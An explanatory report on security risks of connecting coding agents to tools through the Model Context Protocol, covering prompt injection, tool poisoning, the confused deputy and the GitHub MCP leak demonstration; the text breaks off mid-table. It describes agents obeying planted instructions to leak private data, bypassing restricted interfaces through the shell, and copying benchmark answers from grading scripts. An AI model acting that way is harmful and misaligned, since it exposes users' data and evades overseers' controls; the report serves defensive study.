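# Security trade-offs of giving coding agents broad tool access through the Model Context Protocol

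## How the Model Context Protocol gives a coding agent power

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and writes code, runs commands and calls tools over many steps with little supervision. If a developer asks it to fix a failing login test, for example, the agent opens files, runs the test, edits the code and reruns the test until it passes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets coding agents and other AI applications discover and call external tools, such as an issue tracker, a database, a cloud account or a company's chat system. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created it at Anthropic, which released it on 25 November 2024.

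An agent that can read production logs finds faults faster, but it can also leak the logs. Developers connect tools because the agent is of little use without them, and most protections make it somewhat less useful.

### The permissions an agent starts with

A coding agent on a developer's laptop already has considerable power before anyone connects an MCP server. An operating system normally gives a program the rights of the account that started it, so an agent that a developer launches from a terminal can read the files the developer can read, run the same commands and reach the same network addresses. Google Cloud warns its customers that coding agents generally run "with all the privileges of the user".

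Security engineers call this kind of power ambient authority, meaning that a program can use it merely because it runs in a given account or environment, whether or not the task calls for it. Credentials matter most. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026), a Microsoft analysis, lists API keys, tokens and certificates that sit in environment variables or mounted files, where any command the agent runs can read them. (A token here is a string that proves permission to use a service, and whoever holds it can usually use that service.) Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (2026) points out that command-line tools for cloud services also usually keep their credentials in a file on disk.

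The textbook answer is least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. An administrator can easily list those permissions for a program that sends out invoices. Listing them for a coding agent is harder because nobody knows the task until the developer types it, and the task changes along the way. A failing test may require a new package, then a change to the database, then a fix in another repository. Goel treats shell access (the ability to run any command) as essential to a coding agent's job, and blames the unconstrained credentials and network access around the shell. An agent with narrow permissions also stops more often to ask for wider ones. Developers who build autonomous agents regard such confirmations as friction, according to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog.

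### One hundred connectors or twenty-five

MCP adds reach to this starting position, and it does so cheaply. Suppose that a company uses 5 AI applications and wants each of them to work with 20 services. Without a shared standard, every pairing needs its own connector, with its own way of logging in and its own description of what the service can do:

5 × 20 = 100 connectors.

With a shared protocol, each application implements the protocol once and so does each service:

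5 + 20 = 25 implementations.

A sixth application would have required 20 more connectors under the old arrangement but requires only one implementation under MCP. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) gives the general form, in which M applications and N tools need up to M × N integrations without MCP. Nobody would have built all 100 connectors, and the missing ones accidentally limited what agents could reach. Someone had to want a pairing enough to write its connector, which gave them some occasion to think about what it allowed. Once the 25 MCP implementations exist, all 100 pairings work, including those that no one has thought about. The same paper observes that MCP has no mandatory review of servers. Users typically install them straight from source repositories, whereas earlier plugin stores had a central point for vetting.

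The saving has attracted developers. In July 2026 the maintainers reported on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that its main software development kits, the ready-made libraries for building clients and servers, were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month. The TypeScript and Python kits had each passed one billion total downloads. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a slightly lower monthly figure of over 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year, and reports more than 950 MCP servers in the directory for Anthropic's Claude products. Download counts overstate the number of people involved, because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but the growth is hard to dispute.

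In December 2025, Anthropic gave the MCP standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund it co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the non-profit Linux Foundation. The project's maintainers kept their existing way of making decisions, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*.

### One request, from prompt to result

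Every exchange involves three pieces of software. The host is the application the user runs, such as the code editor Visual Studio Code or Anthropic's agent Claude Code, and it connects the language model to everything else. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. For each server, the host runs a small component called a client, which manages the connection to that server.

Suppose a developer has connected a server for the company's issue tracker and asks the agent to fix the bug in ticket 214. The host's client first requests the server's tools with a `tools/list` message. The server returns a list that gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally defines the inputs the tool accepts. Under the July 2026 revision of the protocol, a server may fit this list to the caller's permissions, so a read-only account never receives a tool for deleting tickets.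 Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also allows the list to change later.

The host then merges the lists from all its servers into one registry, as sample code in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* shows, and places the tool descriptions in the model's context, the text the model reads before producing its next output. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that most clients loaded every description at the start, so an agent with thousands of tools had to read hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which models process language) before it reached the user's request. Newer hosts load fewer descriptions up front. Claude Code, for example, searches the catalogue by default and loads descriptions as it needs them, according to Anthropic's documentation. In both cases, the model chooses a tool based on a description that the server's author wrote.

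Next, the model generates a structured request containing the name of the ticket-reading tool and the number 214. So far the model has only produced text, so nothing has happened in the outside world. The host intercepts the text, may ask the user for approval, and has the client send it to the server as a `tools/call` message.

The server carries out the call with its own credentials, typically an issue-tracker token that the user supplied at set-up or granted through a login page. The token can therefore stay out of the model's context, which prevents the model from repeating it. However, the issue tracker receives a valid request from an authorised account, with no indication of what prompted it.

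The result, in this case the text of ticket 214, returns through the client. The host adds it to the context, and the model reads it and starts the next step. The context now contains the ticket writer's words alongside the developer's request. Private material enters the context too. Anthropic's engineers describe an agent that copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a Salesforce customer record. The full transcript passes through the model twice, first when the agent retrieves it from Google Drive and again when it writes it to Salesforce.

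Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and the host must enforce this. This separation is useful because a weather service, for example, doesn't need to read a ticket. But it only covers direct access. All the servers' outputs enter the model's context, and the model can include anything it finds there in a call to any server in the registry.

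Much therefore depends on the host, and the protocol leaves the host's internal design largely to its developers. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) makes this point and shows code from NextChat, a chat application, that passes the model's tool calls to servers with no approval step. The wording of the standard permits this. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and the word has its formal meaning in the document only when written in capitals. The 2026 text on tools states that there "SHOULD" always be a human who can deny calls, which is a strong recommendation in standards language. The reason, according to the 2025 specification, is that MCP itself cannot enforce these principles at the protocol level.

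### Local and remote servers

What a bad server can do depends on where it runs. The host starts a local server as a process on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it over stdio, the standard input and output streams that programs use to pass text to one another. A remote server runs on someone else's computer, communicates over HTTP, and typically serves many users at once. According to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), a local server shares the host's trust boundary, while a remote one must handle login and access control as any web application does.

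Local and remote servers carry different risks, and neither is always safer. A local server may run with all the system access of the user's account, so one written by a dishonest author could read the developer's files without going through the model. A remote server cannot open files on the laptop and receives only what the agent sends it. But its operator handles tokens for all its users, so a single break-in can affect them all.

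### Why a model follows text that it should only read

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider writes text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. A sentence in a bug report, web page or code comment can be enough if it reads like a request and the agent has the tools to fulfil it. The outsider needs no password and exploits no flaw in the server's code. When the text is in a tool's description rather than its output, the attack is called tool poisoning.

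The cause is how language models take in text. ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes the programmer Simon Willison: "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens". The developer's request, the tool descriptions and the text of ticket 214 all become one sequence, and the model computes what should come next from the whole of it. Hosts mark which parts came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to give the user's part more weight. But the marks are themselves part of the sequence, and giving the user's part more weight is only a tendency the model learned from examples. Training can strengthen that tendency but does not guarantee that it will hold for every text an attacker might write.

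Older software had a similar problem. If a web form pastes a visitor's name into a database command, the visitor can type database commands in place of a name. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never interprets the name as part of the command, but a language model has no separate channel for data.

A coding agent also cannot ignore every instruction it meets in a file, because it needs some of them. A software project's README (the file that introduces it) explains how to build the code and run the tests, and a good agent follows those instructions. In one of Goel's scenarios, an attacker adds commands to a README as if they were part of the normal analysis, and the agent runs them with whatever credentials the environment holds. A malicious README differs from a legitimate one in its author's intention, which does not appear in the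 text. *Exposed by Design* (2026) stresses that agents nevertheless read tool descriptions and the contents of resources as trusted context before they form a call.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gave this kind of failure its name. It tells a story, which Hardy calls "nearly true", about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a runnable form, in a system directory. The compiler had permission to write in that directory because it recorded statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory, according to Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026). Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file.

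The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the operating system checked whether *the compiler* could. It could, so its debugging output overwrote the bills, with no failed permission check or stolen password. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, attributes the problem to two sources of authority in one program. The compiler could write to the user's files on the user's behalf and to system files on its own, and nothing tied the debugging file's name to the user's authority. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority can use.

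An agent with MCP servers fits the description well. It holds the developer's authority over tickets, databases and cloud accounts, and it takes in text from people who have no such authority. Tymshare could fix its compiler, for example by making it check the user's own rights before writing to a file the user had named, but no single code change will fix an agent, because its confusion comes from how the model interprets language. Designers who cannot count on removing the confusion have to limit what a confused agent can access.

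### Three harmless servers and one dangerous agent

How tightly to limit an agent depends on its combination of tools. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. For example, a support team might connect three servers to an agent that has no other tools.

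| Server | What the agent can do through it | If it were the only server |
|---|---|---|
| Bug reports | Read reports that any member of the public can file | A stranger's text reaches the model, but there is nothing secret to take |
| Customer database | Look up customer records, without changing them | Private data reaches the model, but only staff give it requests and nothing leaves |
| E-mail | Send a message to any address | The agent can write to outsiders, but has no secrets to send |

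An administrator who examined the bug-report, customer-database and e-mail servers one at a time could reasonably approve each of them. Suppose a stranger then files a bug report containing a request for the model to e-mail out customer records. When an employee asks the agent to sort the week's reports, the model reads the request and follows it, looking up the records and passing them to the e-mail tool. The records leak even though each server received a well-formed request from an authorised client and the servers stayed separate, with the bug-report server never touching the database.

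The post on the Model Context Protocol blog concludes that risk is a property of the session, not of any single server. In the maintainers' view, MCP makes the chain easier to assemble because users routinely combine tools from several servers. The number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of servers. Twenty servers make 1,140 sets of three, far more than any security team will examine.

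A coding agent usually needs fewer than three MCP servers to complete the trifecta. With an unrestricted shell and a network connection, it can already read the developer's files and send them out, so it lacks only text from a stranger. The maintainers cite a demonstration in which researchers planted instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. The agent had an MCP server for the calendar and a tool for running code on the local machine, and the code-running tool made the theft possible. The maintainers add that such a tool is equally dangerous whether it arrives through MCP or comes with the host. It would therefore be unfair to blame the protocol for the trifecta itself, although for many coding agents, connecting to one source of public text is enough to complete it.

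In principle, a host could detect the dangerous combination and intervene. An MCP server can label its tools with annotations, including hints that a tool only reads, may destroy something, or interacts with the outside world. A tool without annotations is treated as potentially destructive and open to the outside. But none of the existing hints marks a tool as a reader of private data, and five proposals for further labels were still open in March 2026. The server's author also writes these labels, so an untrusted server's labels may be false. To guarantee that data cannot leave, the maintainers point to network controls and sandboxes, in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits the files and addresses a program can reach.

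Breaking the trifecta blocks this route to data theft but doesn't prevent destructive actions. An agent can delete a database without a channel to the outside, and possibly without an attacker being involved.

### Obeyed injections, leaked credentials and plain mistakes

A small experiment in Goel's paper produced each of these failures. It gave GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, tools for reading and writing files, running shell commands, making web requests and starting an automated pipeline. The agent went through each of four scenarios ten times without defences and ten times with a simple defence suited to the scenario, for 80 runs in all. Goel counted a run as unsafe if the agent went beyond the scope of its task.

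In the injection scenario, a file in the repository contained planted instructions, and nine of the ten undefended runs were unsafe. If the agent obeys such instructions, the outsider who planted them can use its tools until the session ends.

The results for credentials were worse. The undefended agent accessed secrets in its environment variables in all ten runs of one scenario, and a pipeline script sent secrets out in all ten runs of another. A leaked credential can cause harm long after the agent has stopped, because anyone who has it can use it from anywhere until it expires or its owner revokes it. Credentials can also leak without being stolen. Goel gives the example of a failed build job that prints API keys in its error log, exposing them even though they don't appear in anything the agent itself writes.

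The remaining scenario had no attacker. The task required only reading and writing files, but the agent used the shell in four runs out of ten. That was the lowest rate of the four scenarios and perhaps the most instructive, because the agent chose a more powerful tool than the task required. Goel reports that the simple defences substantially reduced unsafe behaviour. For this scenario, the defence was a list of permitted tools.

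Ten runs per scenario are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably, and the same author designed the traps and the defences. The percentages are best read as proof that the failures occur readily, and they give little indication of how often they occur in a working company. But the case without an attacker does show a limit of screening for hostile text. When an agent misreads its task or picks too powerful a tool, there is no hostile text to detect, and the damage depends largely on what the agent's credentials allow.

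## What MCP servers add to an agent that already has a command line

Most coding agents can run shell commands, and many services that publish an MCP server also offer a command-line program that does much the same work. For example, an agent can read a GitHub issue and open a pull request through either GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, or its MCP server. Anyone deciding whether to connect the server has to consider what useful work it makes possible and what power it gives the agent beyond what the shell already provides.

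An agent with a shell does not need an MCP server to access GitHub. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had agents find an issue in a private repository, create a branch, apply and commit a supplied patch, open a pull request and count the files in a directory. After each run, the researchers inspected the repository instead of trusting the agent's report. Two of the seven hosts they tested, pi and Tau, have no MCP support, and each completed all four of its runs in the main experiment with `git`, `gh` and a shell. This result applies only to services with a mature command-line program, which many internal company tools lack.

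### One pull request by three routes

With `gh`, the model writes a shell command and the host runs it. With the MCP server, the model fills in a structured request for a named tool such as `create_pull_request`. In a newer arrangement that combines the two, the model writes a short script that calls the server's tools as functions, the host runs the script in a sandbox, and only the script's final output returns to the model.

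| Route | Credential | Who can restrict it | What a log can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gh` in the shell | The developer's own login | Whoever grants the login its permissions; the host, command by command | The text of each command, in the host's records |
| MCP tool | The server's token | Whoever issues the token; whoever configures the server; the host, tool by tool | Each tool's name and inputs, at the host and at the server |
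| Script that calls MCP tools | The server's token | Whoever issues the token; whoever configures the server; whoever sets the sandbox's limits | The script and its output at the host; the individual calls at the server |

The separate token is probably MCP's main security advantage here. A developer's login usually covers every repository the developer works on, while the server's token can cover just one. Central logging is also easier, because a company can route all its agents' calls through one gateway, a program between the agents and the servers. Shell commands are harder to review in bulk. In *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), agents in a simulated software company had only a shell, and the median shell call contained four commands.

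These advantages shrink if the agent can bypass the MCP server. In 21 earlier runs by Alier Forment and colleagues with GitHub's MCP server attached, only six used its tools exclusively. Another six finished the job through the shell without calling an MCP tool, and in four the agent called GitHub's web API directly. Instructing the agent to use the assigned interface made little difference. For the main experiment, the researchers gave the MCP server its own credential and pointed the shell at an empty configuration directory so that `gh` would fail. A company that connects a restricted server has to do something similar, or the developer's full login remains available to the agent.

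### The argument over command-line tools

Several well-known developers think that command-line tools make most MCP servers unnecessary. Zechner (2025) argued in *MCP vs CLI* that many servers, such as GitHub's, merely wrap existing programs. Willison wrote in November 2025 that he no longer used MCP at all with coding agents. Peter Steinberger, who created the agent OpenClaw, argues that models pick up a new command-line program more easily than a new MCP tool because they have read decades of shell manuals, tutorials and answered questions, whereas tool schemas are recent.

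If Steinberger is right, small models should be the first to struggle with MCP. The smallest model that Alier Forment and colleagues tested, with 27 billion parameters, did not complete the job in two of its twelve runs in the main experiment. Both of those runs used the command line, and with the same two hosts the model completed the job through MCP. This is one model on one task, but it counts against a simple version of the argument.

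Anthropic, which has an interest in MCP's success, concedes that command-line programs work well on a developer's machine. It argues for MCP on the grounds that agents in phone apps, browsers and cloud platforms may have no shell. One remote MCP server can reach all of these agents, and a standard sign-in replaces each program's own method. Anthropic says the command line best suits "quick, permissive integrations in local environments", and it expects mature services to offer both a command-line program and an MCP server.

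Companies also want actions that are "typed, auditable, and permissioned", according to *MCP vs. CLI*, a Scale Labs study by Hou, Dumitru and colleagues (2026). A typed action names its tool and follows a schema, so an administrator can allow a tool that opens pull requests and block one that deletes files. Rules for shell commands are harder to write because many different commands can delete the same file.

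Zechner tested his own position and called the contest "a wash". He wrote terminalcp, a tool that lets an agent operate debuggers and other terminal programs, with both MCP and command-line versions. Both versions succeeded in all ten runs of each of three tasks. The MCP version was 23% faster and 2.5% cheaper.

Judging by Zechner's logs, some of the speed may have come from skipping a security check. Claude Code checked every shell command for malicious content but did not check MCP calls. Since terminalcp can start any terminal program, connecting it effectively gave the agent a second shell without that check. MCP can therefore add power to an agent that already has a shell, contrary to what some critics say, although Claude Code may have changed since August 2025.

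### Why the shell scores higher

Larger experiments appear to favour the terminal by a wide margin. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow, 2026) reports a test of agents on 729 tasks across three business platforms. Agents with a terminal completed 73% to 79% of the tasks, depending on the model, while agents with off-the-shelf MCP servers completed 33% to 39%.

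Missing tools explain much of the difference. An MCP agent asked to order an iPad found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing the order, so it filed a support ticket instead. The MCP agents came closest to matching the other agents on the platform whose server offered only seven tools, because those tools could create, read, change or delete any kind of record. Bechard and colleagues blame the limited range of tools rather than the protocol.

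Mak and colleagues compared a shell with typed tools using Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In a simulated software company, agents with only the shell scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher than agents with a catalogue of 60 typed tools. On tasks from banking, consulting and law, their lead was 4.8 to 7.4 points. Giving agents both, as a developer does by connecting an MCP server to a coding agent, brought no detectable improvement over the shell alone on either set of tasks.

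Hou and colleagues tested the same two models but made the tools identical across both interfaces by generating each shell command from an MCP tool's schema. On 50 long tasks, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 performed about equally well with either interface. The older Opus 4.6 did better with shell commands on data-heavy tasks (17.7% success versus 8.5% with MCP) and better with MCP on lighter ones (11.8% versus 7.3% with shell commands).

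The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that current models gain mainly from what a shell can reach and much less from how they call tools. The extra reach that raises the score is also what an administrator would want to remove for security. Mak and colleagues saw this problem during development, when some agents with a shell copied answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts or read the simulated co-workers' files instead of asking the co-workers. The researchers blocked both shortcuts before the runs they reported.

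Neither MCP nor the command line is reliably cheaper. For each task solved, Opus 4.8 cost $18.90 through MCP and $25.10 through the command line, while GPT-5.5 cost $25.20 through MCP and $12.80 through the command line. Hou and colleagues attribute the reversal to the hosts, because the one running Opus saved large MCP results to files, while the one running GPT-5.5 sent them to the model repeatedly. Alier Forment and colleagues compared 13 matched pairs of runs, in which MCP used from 0.43 to 29 times as much input text as the command line, with a median of 0.93. The two interfaces failed equally often, in 3 of 19 runs each. A widely quoted claim that MCP uses 35 times as much text is therefore a poor estimate for a typical task.

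These experiments measure completed tasks, text and money, but not how much time a connected server saves a developer. The evidence for that benefit is mostly indirect. Brennenstuhl (2026), in *Oh-My-Pi (OMP)*, makes a reasonable case for servers that look up current documentation. Models learn from old code, and Brennenstuhl cites a 2025 study in which 19.7% of the software packages that models recommended did not exist. An attacker can register one of those names and wait for someone to install the package. Newer models probably do better, but their knowledge still stops at a training cutoff.

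Brennenstuhl describes a personal set-up without measuring its effect, and Zechner found that Context7, one of the recommended servers, gave useless advice about his own libraries. Brennenstuhl also warns that every search result brings a third party's text into the agent's context and that a search query can leak private code. An agent working on private code already has one part of the lethal trifecta, access to private data, and a search server can add the other two, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

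### The cost of a long tool list

A model knows `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, from its training, but it has to read a description of each MCP tool. In *Too many MCPs*, Willison cites the developer Geoffrey Huntley's estimate that descriptions of the 93 tools then defined by GitHub's MCP server took up 55,000 tokens. Before any work began, they filled nearly a third of an agent's usable context of about 176,000 tokens.

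Many hosts also send the whole list again with every request. By August 2026 the GitHub server in the experiment by Alier Forment and colleagues offered 44 tools. If a task takes 20 exchanges, the model receives

44 × 20 = 880 tool descriptions,

for a job that needs only a handful of tools. Providers charge much less for repeated text, which softens the bill but doesn't free any space in the context.

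GitHub responded by letting users choose individual tools. Before that, someone who needed only the tools for reading files and pull requests had to load two groups containing 27 tools. GitHub found that loading 3 to 10 of the most-used tools cut context use by about 60% to 90% compared with its default groups.

Searching for tools on demand, as Claude Code does, also shortens the list, leaving fewer irrelevant tools for the model to pick by mistake. In Anthropic's November 2025 example with more than 50 tools, searching reduced the context used before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Accuracy on Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries rose from 49% to 74% for Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5.

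### Calling MCP tools from code

Scripts that call MCP tools reduce context use in two ways. The agent opens only the tool definitions it needs, which the host can present as files in a folder, and the scripts pass large results from one tool to the next without sending them through the model. In November 2025, Anthropic calculated that loading definitions on demand would reduce usage from 150,000 text tokens to 2,000 in its example of copying a meeting transcript into Salesforce. Sending a two-hour transcript through the model could add another 50,000 tokens.

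The 98.7% saving comes from a single illustration with a very long tool list. In Anthropic's later tests on complex workflows, processing results in code saved roughly 37%. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) ran a controlled test with 42 simulated tools and three open models, and found savings of 70% to 90%. The success rate also rose by 13 points for one model and 19 for another, with no clear change for the third. These results depended on details of the set-up, such as the notes on what each tool returns. When Rai removed those notes, success fell by 23 and 40 points for two of the models. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) covers 14 models, 11 of which did at least as well with scripts as with ordinary tool calls.

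Scripts are better for privacy because they can move customer records between two services without the records entering the model's context. The MCP client can also replace names and addresses with placeholders in whatever the model does see. But a script may make dozens of calls without pausing for the model or a person to notice a mistake. In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found that scripts used less text and ran faster at similar quality, but had a much larger attack surface, partly because text returned by a tool can end up inside running code.

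A script with the same access as an ordinary shell would lose the protection of a fixed tool catalogue. Mak and colleagues ran theirs in a restricted environment with no shell, where it could act only through the approved tools. It scored about 21 points below the plain shell in the simulated company and 8 points below on the professional tasks. They recommend this setup where security rules require a fixed catalogue, and a plain shell where the company can isolate whatever the agent runs.

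### A hidden tool and the token behind it

A shorter tool list can improve security as well as save context. The model reads less text written by server developers, which might contain planted instructions, and an agent that misreads its task has fewer actions to choose from. The security benefit depends on where the list is shortened. If a user switches off a tool at GitHub's server, the agent can no longer call it through that server. If the host only delays loading the tool's description, it saves a similar amount of context, but the agent can still find and use the tool.

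Neither method changes what the token permits. Suppose a server offers only two tools for reading, but its token allows writing to 40 repositories. If the token is in a configuration file that the agent's shell can read, the agent could use the shell to write to all 40.

With an older "classic" access token, GitHub's MCP server checks the token's scopes (the actions and resources it permits) and hides the tools they don't allow. With a newer fine-grained token, the server shows every tool and relies on GitHub's API to refuse calls the token does not allow, so an agent with few permissions still sees a long list. Selecting fewer tools does not narrow a token's permissions, so an agent with only two tools can still have a great deal of power if its classic token is broad.

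A developer has to shorten the tool list to save context and, separately, narrow the token to limit the damage. For the pull-request job, a suitable token would cover one repository, with permission to read issues, write code and open pull requests. If a fix required a change in a second repository, the developer would have to widen this token or issue another.

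## Private data exposed through trusted GitHub and Supabase tools

On 26 May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs published a demonstration in which an agent with a broad GitHub token copied private information into a public repository. The agent used GitHub's official MCP server, and its user had only asked it to look at some bug reports. That summer another security company, General Analysis, produced a similar leak through the MCP server of Supabase, a database service.

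### A harmless request about a Pacman game

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration account with one public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private repositories containing personal projects and sensitive information about the user. The researchers connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, through the GitHub MCP server. They used Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model.

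Anyone on GitHub can open an issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository. Playing the attacker, the researchers opened one in the Pacman repository and put instructions for an AI agent in it. Then, as the account's owner, they asked Claude to look at the repository's open issues. Claude found the planted instructions and followed them. It read from the private repositories and put what it found in a pull request in the Pacman repository.

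The pull request revealed the user's salary, their plan to move to South America, and details of the private repositories, including one named Jupiter Star. It was in a public repository, so anyone could read it, including the attacker.

By default, Claude Desktop requires the user to confirm each tool call. An attentive user could have stopped the leak by denying the agent access to a private repository when it was supposed to be reading public bug reports. However, Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow".

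### Working tools and an account-wide token

None of the tools was malicious. They read the issue, read the files and opened a pull request as designed, and each call carried a valid token from an account with permission to make it. This was not tool poisoning, because the attacker wrote only a bug report, which a legitimate tool then fetched.

GitHub therefore had no faulty server code to repair, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem alone with server-side patches. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* likewise described everything as "working as designed". The model did make a mistake by following the planted text, but Invariant Labs expects any agent that uses the GitHub server to be vulnerable, whatever the model. It also reports that many off-the-shelf prompt injection detectors miss this attack.

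That mistake led to a leak because the agent was using the owner's token. The attacker could write in the public repository's issues but could not read the private repositories, while the token allowed both. Once the agent acted on the attacker's text with that token, it became a confused deputy, and GitHub's boundary between public and private repositories no longer protected the private ones.

The GitHub server also supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta by itself: private data in private repositories, untrusted text in public issues, and a way to send data out through public pull requests. A security team looking for dangerous combinations of servers could have missed the risk, because it came from a single server from a reputable publisher.

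Users can still easily end up with a broad token. GitHub (2026) advertises that the server works across any repository the user can access, and most of the repository tools in its documentation require the `repo` scope. On a classic token, that scope covers every repository the account can reach and cannot be narrowed to a single one.

### Would a narrower token have been enough?

The attack would have failed if the user had issued a token for the Pacman repository alone, because GitHub would have refused the agent's first attempt to read a private repository. A sceptic might therefore blame the user for issuing the wrong token.

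A narrower access token would have prevented the leak of private data in this demonstration. The request concerned one public repository, and GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens can be limited to a single repository. GitHub recommends granting the minimum permissions and using separate tokens for separate projects. A narrow token works however persuasive the planted text is, because GitHub enforces the token's permissions regardless of why the agent makes a request.

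The advice becomes harder to follow as a developer's work spreads out. Suppose that a developer works on 12 repositories. Twelve tokens are enough for tasks that stay inside one repository, but a task that touches two needs a token for that pair, and there are

12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 pairs.

Few developers would maintain 66 tokens, and most would rather issue one token for all 12 repositories. Developers also have to choose the token before the agent starts, when they may not know where the bug is. Invariant Labs accepts that token permissions offer some protection but says they often "impose rigid constraints that limit an agent's functionality". The company sells an alternative, so it has a reason to stress the point, but the problem is real for a developer who has to reissue a token halfway through a task.

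Narrowing the token's access doesn't prevent leaks when a task needs both a public and a private repository. For example, to reply to a public bug report about a fault in private code, the agent has to read both the report and the code, then write in public. Even the narrowest token that allows this also lets the agent publish the private code.

Another option is to let the agent read but not publish. GitHub's server has a read-only mode with no tools for changing anything, which would have prevented the pull request. The agent could still have summarised the issues, as the user asked, but it could not have opened a pull request with a fix, which is much of the reason for connecting a coding agent to GitHub.

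### One repository per session

Invariant Labs proposes a runtime rule that limits the agent to one repository per session. Its product, Guardrails, compares each GitHub call with the earlier ones and blocks it if the repository or its owner is different. The developer can keep a broad token and doesn't need to choose a repository in advance, because the agent's first call determines which repository it can use for that session.

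Suppose a company has a public repository, `web-client`, and two private ones, `billing-api` and `shared-library`. A customer opens a public issue to report that invoices show the wrong total.

| What the agent tries to do | Purpose | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issue in `web-client`, then correct the code there | Legitimate fix | Allowed |
| Read the issue in `web-client`, read `billing-api`, then post its contents in `web-client` | Leak | Stopped at the second step |
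| Read the issue in `web-client`, read `billing-api`, then correct the calculation there | Legitimate fix | Stopped at the second step |
| Change a function in `shared-library`, then update `billing-api` to match | Legitimate maintenance | Stopped at the second step |

The leak and the invoice fix begin with the same two calls, so a rule that compares repository names treats them the same way. Only the third call differs, and to judge it the system would have to track where the data came from. Blocking the maintenance task is easier to avoid. If only employees can write in the two private repositories, a company could reasonably exempt that pair from the rule.

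The developer can still get the invoice bug fixed by reading the report, starting a second session for `billing-api` and describing the fault there. Even if the developer pastes in the whole issue, including the planted text, the rule prevents the second session from posting anything in `web-client`. This takes perhaps a few minutes per bug, and the developer again has to carry information between repositories, which the agent was supposed to do.

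The rule covers only calls that pass through Guardrails. An agent with a shell and a logged-in `gh` could reach a second repository without making an MCP call, as some agents did in the experiment by Alier Forment and colleagues. The rule also doesn't cover private data from outside the repositories. If the agent can read the developer's calendar, it can copy an appointment into a public issue while working with only one repository. GitHub's tool for finding repositories takes a search phrase instead of a repository name, so it needs its own rule.

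Someone also has to decide what counts as a session. GitHub (2026) announced that the July 2026 revision of MCP would remove sessions from the protocol, which makes large deployments easier to run. After that change, a server cannot rely on the protocol to determine whether two requests belong to the same conversation, so the host, or a gateway that sees the whole exchange, has to keep track.

A narrow token has neither of these weaknesses, since GitHub checks it on every request that uses it. The token is the better protection for a developer who works mostly in one repository, provided the shell has no broader login. The one-repository rule is more useful to someone who moves between many repositories but rarely needs two at once. According to DevClass, the researchers presented the rule as a mitigation and did not believe the underlying problem had an easy solution.

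### GitHub's checks on secrets and hidden text

GitHub has since added several protections to the server. One scans the inputs of tool calls that involve public repositories and blocks any call that contains a secret, such as an access key. The user can review a blocked call and, in most cases, allow it. GitHub introduced the scan partly to defend against planted text that tricks an agent into pasting credentials, and made it free on all plans.

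The scan would probably not have stopped the leak in the Pacman demonstration, because a salary, a plan to emigrate and the name of a private repository do not look like keys. GitHub states that the feature "won't stop non-secret data leaks". The scan is still worth having because a leaked key, unlike a leaked salary, gives an attacker continuing access. Its drawback for the developer is an occasional false alarm.

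The scan is on by default for public repositories and also covers private repositories that have GitHub's paid Advanced Security product. A related feature, which left its trial phase in May 2026, lets a developer ask the agent to check new code for secrets before committing it. It works only in repositories with Secret Protection, another paid product, and guards more against a developer's own mistakes than against an attacker.

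In December 2025, GitHub's MCP server began removing invisible characters, unsafe HTML and text hidden in code block formatting from issues and pull requests before the model reads them. This filtering is on by default, and users lose almost nothing because hidden text rarely contains useful information.

Sanitising brings the text the model reads closer to what a person sees on the page, so a maintainer who checks an issue before giving it to the agent can trust that check more. But an attacker can also write a request in ordinary visible sentences, which the server would not remove.

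### Hidden tools and the three types of token

GitHub also adjusts the tools it offers according to the type of token. How this affects a leak depends mostly on which repositories the token covers. The last column below shows how each treatment would affect the Pacman demonstration.

| Type of token | How the server treats it | Effect on the Pacman leak |
|---|---|---|
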